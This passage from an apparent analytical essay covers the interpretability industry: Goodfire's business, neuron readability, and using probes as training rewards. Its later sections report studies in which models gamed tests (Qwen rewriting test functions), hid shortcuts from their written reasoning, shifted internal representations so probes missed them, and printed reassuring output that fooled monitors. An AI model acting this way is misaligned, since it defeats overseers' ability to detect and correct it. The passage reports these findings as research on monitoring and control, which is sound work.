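Goodfire, whose researchers traced Olmo's faults to its preference data, is a fairly direct test of the value condition. Anthropic and Google can fund interpretability with revenue from their models, but Goodfire has no frontier model to sell, so it depends on customers paying for its tools or on investors. So far, its funding from investors is much more visible than its revenue from customers.

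### From a chat window to Silico

Investors put $7 million into Goodfire in 2024, $50 million in 2025 and $150 million in February 2026, a total of $207 million. Anthropic invested in the second round. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Amodei calls interpretability one of the best bets for making neural networks understandable and steerable. The third round, led by the investment firm B Capital, valued the company at $1.25 billion, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. The round's other investors included Salesforce's venture arm and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

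Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation reflects investors' expectations of future sales. At 20 times annual revenue, an invented but plausible multiple, it would correspond to sales of $62.5 million a year. Goodfire names partners in its announcements but gives no revenue figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether it earns that much or almost nothing.

Goodfire's first public release, in 2024, was a chat window where users talked to Llama 3 8B, a small open model, while a sparse autoencoder split the model's activations into features. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* presents this as a way for people to find out what the techniques can and cannot do. The 2025 platform, Ember, let engineers examine and change a model's features from their own programs. By February 2026, Goodfire was offering a "model design environment" that also covered training and monitoring. The current product, Silico,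 comes in versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision.

Goodfire described Ember as "universal, model-agnostic". This makes sense for a seller, because a tool that works on every model has the most potential customers, but it counts against the dependence condition. Goodfire's staff showed how widely their methods apply in *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, the interview in which they also discussed Rakuten's filter for personal data. They strengthened a feature for Gen Z slang in Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, while the model was running. The model's style changed, but it could still use its software tools.

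Goodfire has named Rakuten, Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and two biology organisations, the Arc Institute and Prima Mente, among its customers and partners. The next table covers the four cases where the kind of model is publicly known, including a November 2026 agreement with OpenAI.

| Customer or partner | Model that Goodfire examines | What the customer wants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rakuten | Llama 3.1 8B, running beside the model that answers customers | To remove personal data from messages |
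| Arc Institute | Evo 2, a model of DNA | Biological concepts that the model has learned |
| Prima Mente | A model that analyses DNA fragments in blood | The basis of the model's Alzheimer's predictions |
| OpenAI | OpenAI's own models | To monitor and debug training |

Only OpenAI's models are frontier language models, and Goodfire had announced no such agreement with their developers until November. The company also says it engages "deeply and selectively" with a small number of partners. That is more like a consultancy than the widely installed package some advocates hope for, and a few partners with unusual models may each need something different.

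### Reading a model of DNA in blood

Of Goodfire's customers, those doing science most clearly want an explanation for its own sake. Prima Mente, which SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) calls one of Goodfire's first customers, built an epigenetic model that detects Alzheimer's disease. Epigenetics is the study of chemical marks that affect how cells use their genes without changing the genes themselves. The model analyses cell-free DNA, the short fragments that dying cells release into the blood. These fragments differ by tissue, so a blood sample may contain traces of a disease in the brain.

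A model like this can classify samples well without anyone knowing which properties of the fragments matter. Goodfire examined the model's internals and reported in January 2026 that it relied mainly on fragment length. SiliconANGLE reports that the existing literature had no data on what fragment length could reveal about the disease. Goodfire calls this a new class of biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) and describes the discovery as the first major finding in the natural sciences obtained by reverse-engineering a foundation model.

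If the finding is right, it is more useful than another accurate classifier, because a laboratory can measure fragment length without running a large model and a doctor can understand what the test measures. But the disease may not cause the property that the model relies on. Suppose one clinic supplied most of the patients' samples and another supplied most of the healthy ones, and the first clinic let blood stand longer before processing it. The delay could then make fragment lengths differ between the groups, and a model would use that difference just as readily. Biologists can use interpretability to decide what to check. To settle whether the finding is right, they need samples from new patients, preferably at other hospitals, handled in the same way as samples from healthy people.

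Goodfire's precedent for the study was a paper on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, had co-written it. The researchers extracted concepts new to chess from the program and taught them to a grandmaster. This work was easier to check than the study because the grandmaster could try the concepts out on a board.

For a company like Prima Mente, the dependence condition may well hold. It wants to learn biology from its model, so a model that nobody could read would be worth much less to it, and it might accept some loss of accuracy to avoid that. But that choice concerns only Prima Mente's model. The developers of frontier language models don't build the biology models or receive the money, so even if Goodfire earned a billion dollars a year from biology, OpenAI would have no more incentive to choose a readable design.

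The indirect benefits are more plausible. Revenue from biology can pay for researchers whose methods also work on language models. The research problems also overlap. Goodfire's medical partnerships aim partly to reduce confounders, which are misleading signals like the delay in the example above. An overseer who checks whether a language model behaves well only because it has noticed it is being tested is looking for much the same kind of fault. But neither benefit gives a developer a reason to keep its own architecture readable.

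### "Terrible customers"

In February 2026, shortly after Goodfire's third funding round, McGrath argued online with a critic who assumed that the frontier developers would be among the main customers for the company's techniques for shaping models during training. McGrath thought this highly unlikely for commercial reasons and called the developers "terrible customers".

He expected any one of the several frontier developers to want exclusive rights, which would leave Goodfire close to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. The developer would have to pay an enormous price to make up for the lost sales elsewhere. That would give it an equally large incentive to build the technique itself, and the work was close to what its staff already did well. Goodfire could not easily protect itself by keeping the method secret, because good techniques would probably require major changes to the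 developer's training software, and Goodfire would have to reveal how they worked to install them.

The critic agreed that secrecy would be difficult but doubted that the changes would be so large, since a developer might apply many techniques late in training. He also expected the money to come from an acquisition, after a frontier company had used Goodfire's products or partnered with it for a while. Start-ups that set out to sell themselves to a frontier company had done rather well, and an acquisition would remove most of the obstacles on McGrath's list, because a company doesn't need to hide its methods from its owner. The critic thought nearly all the money was in frontier training and could not see how investors expected to profit without it.

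McGrath's case depends on frontier developers' cooperation, as he partly acknowledged. If Goodfire found a technique that made training safer, it would be worthless unless those developers used it when it mattered, and he had not worked out how that would happen. He therefore would not rule out selling to them. He wanted to be free to offer monitoring tools, which he considered almost certainly harmless, and perhaps techniques that helped alignment while adding a small, bounded amount of capability. He promised that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence. The critic welcomed the promise but wondered how the company could keep it while serving developers who had announced such superintelligence as their aim for the next two or three years.

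The market argument depends a good deal on who was right. If frontier developers don't buy interpretability from outsiders, its commercial value to them has to come from their own in-house work, like the savings from Anthropic's probes. Smaller customers could still support a healthy industry, but it would have little influence on how the largest models are built.

### Inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would place staff inside the company: Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Goodfire's researchers will use its platform to examine the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and to improve alignment.

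The programme has political as well as commercial origins. Anthropic had said it would admit independent evaluators. On 12 September, after details of the Hugging Face break-in alarmed the field, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised such evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls well short of that promise. One of them, Sydney Von Arx, said that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

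Goodfire's role differs from that of the other assessors because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by contrast, describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo will publish two reports and may explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions limited its work.

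If he is right, the agreement is better evidence for the value condition. A company may admit an auditor to reassure the public, but it has less reason to invite people in to debug its training unless it expects to use the results. However, debugging help is less useful to outside overseers, who will learn only what Goodfire and OpenAI decide to publish. The description of the role that Mowshowitz quotes also doesn't mention a fee, so the agreement shows that OpenAI wants the help but not what it would pay.

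The Information reported that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, at least four times its valuation in February. The talks also covered a partnership. Goodfire reportedly turned down the purchase because it thought it could do more good, or at least be more valuable, on its own. The price is an imperfect measure of what interpretability tools are worth, because a buyer would also have acquired scarce researchers and taken a supplier away from its rivals, one of which, Anthropic, had invested in Goodfire. But OpenAI's interest is more informative than a venture fund's, because OpenAI would have used the tools itself.

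The critic was therefore right that a frontier company would want to buy Goodfire, but so far wrong about the outcome. McGrath's forecast is harder to judge. He had doubted that frontier developers would become primary customers, and one agreement without a known price does not make OpenAI one. He had also explicitly allowed for monitoring as a possible exception. His reasoning held up in part. The proposed deal was enormous, as he expected, but sending researchers along with the method turned out to be a simple way around the difficulty of installing it in another company's training software. That may make his other worry more serious, because OpenAI's staff can now closely observe how Goodfire works and might later do without it.

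If OpenAI catches a fault early, it can spend what it saves on a more capable model, so the net effect is as uncertain as in the Olmo experiments.

### Are neurons already readable?

According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Cammarata disputes the main reason for using sparse autoencoders, which is that superposition makes single neurons represent a mix of unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons were understandable all along.

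In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model, Cammarata counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and called them poles. He reports that roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the change to better tools and more modern models, and warns that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job and how far one looks into weak activations.

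He argues that many apparent jumbles are families of related meanings that grew during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think the combination was arbitrary. The field's most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cats and cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports Cammarata's new explanation that the neuron was detecting a V shape common to both.

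Cammarata also uses InceptionV1 as evidence on whether making a network readable reduces its performance. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. When he retrained the network with architectural improvements that engineers had since adopted to help deep layers learn, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. The engineers had wanted better performance, and readability was a side effect. If this holds generally, some design choices could make models more readable without reducing performance, or even while improving it, and developers would make those choices without any encouragement from the market for interpretability tools. But InceptionV1 is an image classifier from the last decade, and the result may not apply to frontier language models.

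Later work supports parts of the claim. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, reports that neurons in language models are mostly inactive, and that short descriptions can capture what they do and help predict when they will fire. In one test, discarding the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2.0, that would raise perplexity from about 7.4 to 7.8.

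Two weeks afterwards, Anthropic published a partly independent check, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for questions on two dissimilar subjects, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, since the program is called John the Ripper. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Shone and Dunlap also found that recalling a fact usually involves many neurons, most of which represent something related to it.

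*Media Monitor* reports that several prominent researchers were unconvinced by Cammarata's essay. Potts called it little more than a hunch and thought it made none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression. Cammarata said that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

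Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Someone could have a label for every neuron and still not understand the model, just as a reader can look up every word in an argument and still fail to follow it. To know whether a model is planning to deceive its users, for example, someone also has to understand how the labelled neurons interact. Missing labels are a bigger problem for calculations that use many neurons. If 97% of neurons have a reliable label and the gaps are random, a calculation that uses 10 neurons has a 74% chance of involving only labelled ones, and a calculation that uses 50 has a 22% chance.

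The choice of texts the researchers used also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a forum post, calls for tests on prompts that differ from ordinary documents, such as gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns the model must learn on the spot. An overseer cares most about unusual situations like these. The post also proposes a useful minimum standard, that an explanation of the model's behaviour should tell people more than reading the prompt would.

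If Cammarata is right, the effect on the dependence condition varies with the designs a developer is choosing between. Among ordinary transformers, the claim weakens dependence, because tools would work well on all of them and a developer would gain little by choosing an especially readable one. Goodfire might also lose business, since customers who can read neurons directly have less need for a specialist's autoencoders.

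The effect could be the opposite when a developer considers replacing written reasoning with latent reasoning. In the invented example from the start, interpretability tools were worth $40 million on the readable design and $30 million on the opaque one, and the opaque design saved $25 million. Suppose reading neurons makes the tools worth $60 million on the readable design but adds nothing on the opaque one, because the opaque design reuses the same neurons for a different purpose at each step. The incentive to stay readable then grows from $10 million to $30 million, which is more than the opaque design saves, so the developer keeps the readable design. If neurons are just as informative in the opaque design, both values rise by the same amount and the incentive stays at $10 million, too little to outweigh the saving.

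Researchers outside the leading companies cannot yet say which case is more likely, because the neuron studies used open models and the companies keep their newest architectures secret. testingthewaters thinks at least some of the results should carry over, but perhaps only until fully recurrent models, which pass their internal state from one step to the next, become standard.

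## Using a model's internal signals as a training reward

Goodfire's most disputed idea is to use interpretability tools during training to control what a model learns, as well as to examine the model afterwards. McGrath set out this idea, which he called intentional design, in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* in February 2026. Developers now train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again, which McGrath compares to steering a bus by a fogged-up rear-view mirror.

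McGrath wants developers to be able to choose what a model learns from each example. A model trained on mathematics problems solved in the voice of a pirate, for instance, gets better at mathematics but also starts to talk like a pirate. A sparse autoencoder can break down the change that each example would make to the model into labelled features, so a developer could in principle keep the improvement in mathematics and discard the pirate speech. Simply deleting the pirate features from every change fails, because the model learns the same habit in another way. McGrath says other algorithms avoid this problem, though so far mostly for fairly simple behaviours.

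If intentional design works, developers will have a strong reason to buy interpretability tools. But a tool that has shaped a model's training may no longer be a reliable check on that model.

### Training a model to correct its inventions

Goodfire's main published test deals with hallucinations, claims that a model invents and presents as fact. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used Google's open model Gemma 3 12B and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers on subjects such as law and biology. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model with web search, identified the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and marked whether each was supported. The team used these labels to train two probes on Gemma's activations. One finds where a claim begins and ends, and the other estimates the probability that Gemma invented it.

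Suppose Gemma writes that a chemist won a prize in 1931, and the probe flags the claim. A program then asks Gemma, in a separate conversation, whether to keep the claim, withdraw it or correct it. Gemma might reply that the year was 1934. Asking Gemini to check every reply during training would be very expensive, so the team collected Gemini's grades for some replies and trained two more probes to predict them, one for withdrawals and one for corrections. These reward probes supply part of the score that Gemma receives in reinforcement learning:

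reward = *L* × *S* × *p*

*p* is the probe's estimated probability that the reply resolves the problem, *L* measures how legible the reply is, and *S* measures whether it is on topic. The original version of Gemma scores *L* and *S* from the reply's text. Multiplying the three numbers makes the probe harder to exploit. If each runs from 0 to 1, a garbled reply that gets 0.99 from the probe but only 0.1 for legibility earns a reward below 0.1.

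The team also ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of Gemma, whose weights never changed. The version in training writes a reply, the frozen copy reads it, and the probe scores the frozen copy's activations. The version in training cannot raise its score by changing how it represents a false claim internally, because only the words it writes affect the score. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) describes a system that looks up documents before answering. The system also keeps its scoring model frozen so that the internal signals keep the same meaning during training.

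Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps of training cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000, or 90 times as much.

### What the training achieved

Invented claims fell by 58%, but most of that reduction came from correcting Gemma's answers as it wrote them.

| Version of Gemma | Reduction in invented claims |
| --- | --- |
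| Trained, answering on its own | 10% |
| Original, with probes running and corrections inserted in the answer | about 31% |
| Trained, with corrections listed separately | 31% |
| Trained, with corrections inserted and the best of 32 attempts chosen | 58% |

Inserted corrections also improve the rest of the answer, probably because Gemma answers more cautiously with them in its context. This effect accounts for 35 of the 58 percentage points. It also occurs in the original model, so about half of the full reduction requires no training on the probes' scores.

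The full system still leaves many errors in place. Of every 100 claims the trained model invented, the probes detected 56. Gemma corrected about 12 of these, withdrew about 20 and mishandled the other 24.

Gemma's other abilities hardly changed. Its scores on ten standard tests mostly stayed within a point of the original's, and the largest change was a two-point fall on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Its answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not avoid errors by saying less. When Gemini compared pairs of answers from the two versions, it preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. However, Gemini also labelled the training data and graded the final results, so the probes may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes that the grading then missed. The team checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

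McGrath finds it surprising that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. According to the paper, however, detection and reward used different probes, and training never rewarded or penalised Gemma for its scores on the detection probes. On the trained model, 85 to 88% of the claims the detection probes flagged were false, and the probes caught 56 to 61% of all false claims. This is useful for a product, but it cannot show whether a detector still works after a model is trained against it.

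The reward probes offer a better test because Gemma was trained to satisfy them. The team used them to choose the best of 32 corrections, first with the frozen copy's activations and then with the trained model's own, and the success rates were essentially the same. That result comes from a single training run and concerns the quality of corrections, not whether a model is hiding something. Prasad and colleagues conclude that in this case, learning to make good corrections was easier than learning to fool the probe, and that more training might change that.

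### How a model can learn to evade a detector

The objection to such training is much older than Goodfire's experiment. Mowshowitz gives the best-known version in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, where he tells developers to train on a model's results and never on the method they use to detect misbehavior. If a detector's reading is part of the training score, a model can raise that score by behaving better or by behaving just as badly in a way the detector misses. A developer who looks only at the detector cannot tell which happened.

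The likelihood of evasion depends partly on how developers use the detector in training, and Nanda distinguishes several methods in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. A developer can send gradients through the probe, which means calculating how each activation should change to lower the probe's score and adjusting the model's weights to match. For example, the imaginary probe from the discussion of misuse filters has weights of (4, −3, 2) and a constant of −2, so activations of (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) give a 75% probability of harm. The gradient points in the same direction as the probe's weights, so training would push the activations in the opposite direction. If they moved to (0.3, 0.4, 0.1), the probability would fall to 14%, even if the model still wrote the same harmful answer.

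If the developer uses the probe's score only as a reward, training uses one number for a whole answer and no gradient from the probe for changing the activations. Training then finds high-scoring answers by trial and error. Nanda finds this less concerning than using the probe's gradients, though he says he doesn't know how much harder it makes evasion. One participant in the discussion expected it to be worse, because trial and error might lead to a more general way of avoiding detection than gradients, which lead to a trick that defeats one particular probe.

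Nanda worries more about developers who retrain the probe repeatedly, for example every 100 steps. If the probe is fixed, the model may learn to evade it, but a new probe trained afterwards can still find the behaviour. When developers keep retraining the probe, it finds the behaviour again each time, and training then removes whatever made it detectable. Nanda expects this eventually to produce a model that probes cannot read at all. A commenter disagreed, arguing that if a new probe could still find the behaviour after the model's representations first changed, it could probably do so after later changes too. Nanda also thinks retraining would probably make the technique more effective, which may give developers more reason to choose it over a fixed probe.

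Later that year, he helped test the reward-only method in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole: the model could rewrite the function that tested its code so that any answer passed. Without a monitor, it learned to do this in all ten training runs. When the team deducted points whenever a probe flagged cheating, without sending gradients through the probe, most runs still ended in cheating.

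Under this scoring, a model can gain by evading the monitor. Passing the tests earned 3 points and code that ran earned another 0.5, so cheating earned 3.5 points, minus a penalty of 3 if the monitor caught it. With a monitor that catches 90% of cheating, the average is 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8 points. An honest attempt averaged about 1.25, because the model could solve roughly 35% of the problems and the monitor would wrongly penalise 10% of attempts. Honest attempts therefore score higher on average at that catch rate, but cheating scores higher if the model finds a method that the monitor catches less than 75% of the time.

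Wong and colleagues found that the model evaded the probe in two stages. At first it cheated in ways that the probe already tended to miss. After cheating had become common, its internal representations also changed, so the probe scored the same text lower on the trained model's activations than on the original's, by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Earlier research had found such changes when developers sent gradients through a probe or made its score the main part of the reward, but in this study an ordinary penalty was enough to produce them.

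A frozen copy like Goodfire's removes the reward for changing representations, since the model's own activations no longer affect its score. It doesn't correct mistakes the probe makes from the start, which Qwen exploited first. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes a lie detector that made such mistakes. The detector responded mainly to whether a statement was true but also relied somewhat on incidental features, and the researchers could write an example by hand that misled it.

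A better probe did not fully solve the problem. Wong and colleagues trained one on cheating from earlier runs of the same task, and it suppressed cheating well. But in new runs with the problems in a different order, the model's representations still shifted by 0.32. A model can therefore behave acceptably while the probe that monitors it becomes less accurate, and observing the model's behaviour would not reveal this.

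Discarding flagged answers, so that the model learned nothing from them, kept its representations from changing to evade the probe, though it could still learn to cheat in ways the probe missed. Wong and colleagues recommend this method for probes. They also tried a task much like Goodfire's, in which a model wrote short biographies and earned points for detail, accuracy and quality. The model learned to fill them with invented facts. The probe caught 68% of hallucinations in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged in this task, and even the improved design reduced the hallucinations only slightly. A well-chosen language model that read the biographies stopped the hallucinations completely.

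The results of the two hallucination experiments are compatible because the training rewarded different things. Gemma got its reward for correcting mistakes and gained nothing by adding dubious facts, whereas Qwen got points for detail, which encouraged it to invent more. Nanda argues more generally that an intervention has to be very robust if a model can do well only by evading it, but can be much less robust if the model has an acceptable alternative. McGrath calls designing training to provide such an alternative "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the calculation that determines how each weight should change.

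### Evidence from written reasoning

The chain of thought provides more evidence about the effect of training on a detector, because people can read it and see what has changed. In OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring*, researchers had GPT-4o read the reasoning of stronger models as they worked on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught cheating far more reliably than a monitor that saw only the models' actions and answers. The researchers then added the GPT-4o monitor to the reward, so that a model lost points for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat.

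Light training of this kind produced models that were both more capable and better aligned. With more training, the models kept cheating but learned to leave their intentions out of their written reasoning. A developer who stopped measuring after the early gains would have concluded that the method worked. This is a serious commercial problem because the product improves immediately, while the training damages a check that the developer may not need until much later.

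Google reported causing a similar effect by accident. It had meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but in one training run the program that assigned the penalty had access to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related words appeared, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

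If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Someone who relied on the reasoning alone would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and did not contribute to any Google product, and the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts at the end.

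Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), more than once. The forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such accidents make it harder to know how well aligned current models are, since bad behaviour may look unintentional if the reasoning is misleading. Developers also use the reasoning of existing models to start training new ones, so new models could learn concealment from older ones. According to the post, Anthropic doesn't rely heavily on written reasoning in its risk assessments and had not made protecting it a top priority.

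The comparison with activations is imperfect because concealment should be harder there. A model can often do something without mentioning it in its reasoning, but its activations carry out the computation itself, so a model that cheats deliberately probably has to represent the cheating somewhere in them. However, Qwen's shifting representations show that this information can move to where a particular probe no longer detects it.

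### Training with one tool and testing with another

McGrath takes the objection seriously and suggests that developers train with some interpretability tools and keep others for testing the finished model. One natural way to divide the tools is by how much compute they need, because a training tool has to run billions of times, while a developer can use far more compute on one thorough examination before release. He would use probes, sparse autoencoders and similar tools in training. For testing, he would reserve activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, and AI agents that investigate a model for as long as they need.

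McGrath acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share assumptions about how models represent concepts, so a model that learned to violate those assumptions might evade all the tools at once. He is more optimistic about activation oracles because they can learn more complicated ways of reading activations. In his February exchange with the critic who doubted Goodfire's business plan, he said he would endorse these training techniques for a frontier model only if researchers found a strong solution to this problem.

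Experiments with text monitors give some reason for doubt. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen against a language model that read its code and flagged cheating, and that monitor's accuracy fell by 43% on the first three runs. Accuracy also fell by 30 to 34% for three other language models that read the same code but had played no part in the training. Qwen had learned to add explanations after its code and to print reassuring test results, which fooled these models too. But all four monitors used the same instructions and did much the same job, so an activation oracle might do better at catching a model trained against a probe. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Prasad and colleagues tested that combination.

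Activation oracles can also fail on models that nobody has trained to evade them. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that researchers trained on models with a known hidden concept. An oracle often became worse at reporting the concept hidden by the model it was trained on, though it could still report concepts hidden by other models. Keeping an oracle out of a model's training is therefore not enough to make the oracle trustworthy, and overseers also need to check what it has learned to ignore.

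Nanda thinks the uncertainty is a reason to do more research. Developers already train on imperfect measures of good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to accept behavioural measures but rule out internal ones. Some things may also be much easier to specify using internal signals, such as whether a model behaved well for the right reasons or only because it knew someone was watching. He doesn't know whether using such methods in frontier training would be good on balance, but he thinks it would clearly be a mistake not to find out.

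One critic replied that developers are right to treat internals differently because they need to keep some way of detecting bad behaviour. If they train on behaviour, they can still check the written reasoning, and if that becomes unreliable, they can check the activations. Once they have trained on the activations as well, they have nothing else to check. If they then stop seeing the bad behaviour, the obvious possibility is that the model now conceals it internally.

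The critic also thought developers put the burden of proof in the wrong place by assuming a method is harmless until someone shows that it causes concealment. As evidence, the critic claimed that Anthropic had originally trained on written reasoning, and that OpenAI kept using one of its training methods without showing that it avoided the problem OpenAI had documented. Developers would probably buy a technique that seemed to stop models from cheating, even without a reliable independent detector to confirm the result.

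Nanda answered that a "held out detector" can mean many things, and that one broken tool doesn't necessarily mean they are all broken. He also thought outsiders could easily check for concealment even if Goodfire never did, and said he would probably get a scholar from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, to do it. Nine months later, Wong's study, which MATS supported and Nanda co-supervised, carried out part of that check. It supports his view that outsiders can measure the problem, but it also supports the critic, because the team found evasion with the reward-only method, which Nanda had considered less worrying.

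They also disagreed about how soon this matters. Nanda expected frontier developers to avoid these methods for now because their highly optimised training software would be troublesome to change. Another participant estimated that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days at most, and Nanda conceded that this version would be only "fairly annoying". Someone else observed that a reward model is essentially a probe on a language model's last layer, and that developers have trained against reward models without ruining interpretability. But a reward model is usually separate from the model being trained, so the comparison is more reassuring about probing a frozen copy, as Goodfire does, than about probing the model in training.

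McGrath's critic came to favour research on how large these effects are, but doubted that Goodfire should do it. A company that sells a training method has a reason to interpret mixed results favourably. The critic also objected that Goodfire had asked employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. McGrath replied that Goodfire no longer included such agreements in its standard paperwork, and accepted that the company would have to earn trust through its actions.

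### Who would pay to keep a tool in reserve

Training on internal signals could be worth more to a developer than any use of probes described so far. Customers notice and dislike false claims, and probes make it affordable to reward a model for avoiding them. Checking every claim would cost 90 times as much. But this does little for the dependence condition, because, as Prasad and colleagues point out, the frozen model that supplies the activations need not be the model being trained. A developer could keep one interpretable model to score answers and use it to train a successor whose internals nobody can interpret.

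Whether customers' and overseers' interests align depends on which signal the developer trains on. Nanda guesses that training a model to write tidier code or adapt to a user's culture would hardly affect anyone's ability to audit it, while training against cheating might make deception in general harder to detect. Hallucination is one of the faults customers most want to remove, but the signals that reveal it are close to those overseers need, because both concern whether a model has grounds to believe what it says. If training against hallucination stops a lie detector from working, customers still get more accurate answers and have no reason to object.

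McGrath's division of tools would protect overseers only as long as developers respected it, and a tool's high running cost would do little to keep developers from training on its judgments. Goodfire's experiment began with a grader that was too expensive to use in training, so the team trained cheaper probes to imitate it. Someone could try the same with an activation oracle once its judgments proved valuable, and the oracle would then no longer be a held-out check. The qualities that led overseers to trust a tool would also make it more attractive as a training reward.

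Developers could get part of the benefit without taking this risk. Using probes only to monitor the original Gemma produced about half of the full reduction in invented claims, and choosing the best of many attempts would probably have reduced them further. But a company that used probes only as monitors, to protect a check its customers never use, might have to sell a less accurate model than its competitors.

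## Lenders that must explain their decisions

Since the 1970s, American consumer lenders have had to tell applicants why they were turned down, whether a loan officer, a table of points or a neural network made the decision. Lenders therefore have to pay for explanations even if they don't want them. Amodei had the duty to explain in mind when he mentioned mortgages. Consumer credit is where legal demand is most likely to keep models readable, if it can do so anywhere.

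### What the law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex, religion and several other characteristics. It also requires them to state specific reasons whenever they take "adverse action", which includes refusing a loan, closing an account or declining to raise a credit limit. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender cannot simply write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or scored too low. It has to name the principal factors it actually used, even if their connection with creditworthiness is obscure, as with the age of a car, the official example.

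Congress wanted to discourage discrimination and to let applicants correct mistakes or improve their credit. But the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". For example, it can write that card balances were too high without saying what balance would have been acceptable.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules strictly to AI. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) said that lenders could not use a model if its complexity prevented them from giving accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model was no defence. A footnote warned that software that explains a model's decisions afterwards produces approximations, and that lenders must check their accuracy, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. A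 second circular, the CFPB's *Adverse Action Notification Requirements and Proper Use of Sample Forms* (2023), dealt with the checklists of reasons that many lenders use. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2023), the agency said that picking the closest reason on the list breaks the law if it isn't the real one, and that lenders must disclose the real one even if it leaves customers "surprised, upset or angered".

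The duty still stands in late 2026, but federal agencies put less pressure on lenders to comply. On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars. In its Federal Register (2025) notice, the agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it would limit its own enforcement to what statutes require. NCLC (2025), a consumer-law organisation, notes that the act, Regulation B and its official interpretations did not change, and that the agency did not criticise any of the withdrawn documents individually. Lawyers can still use the circulars' reasoning in court.

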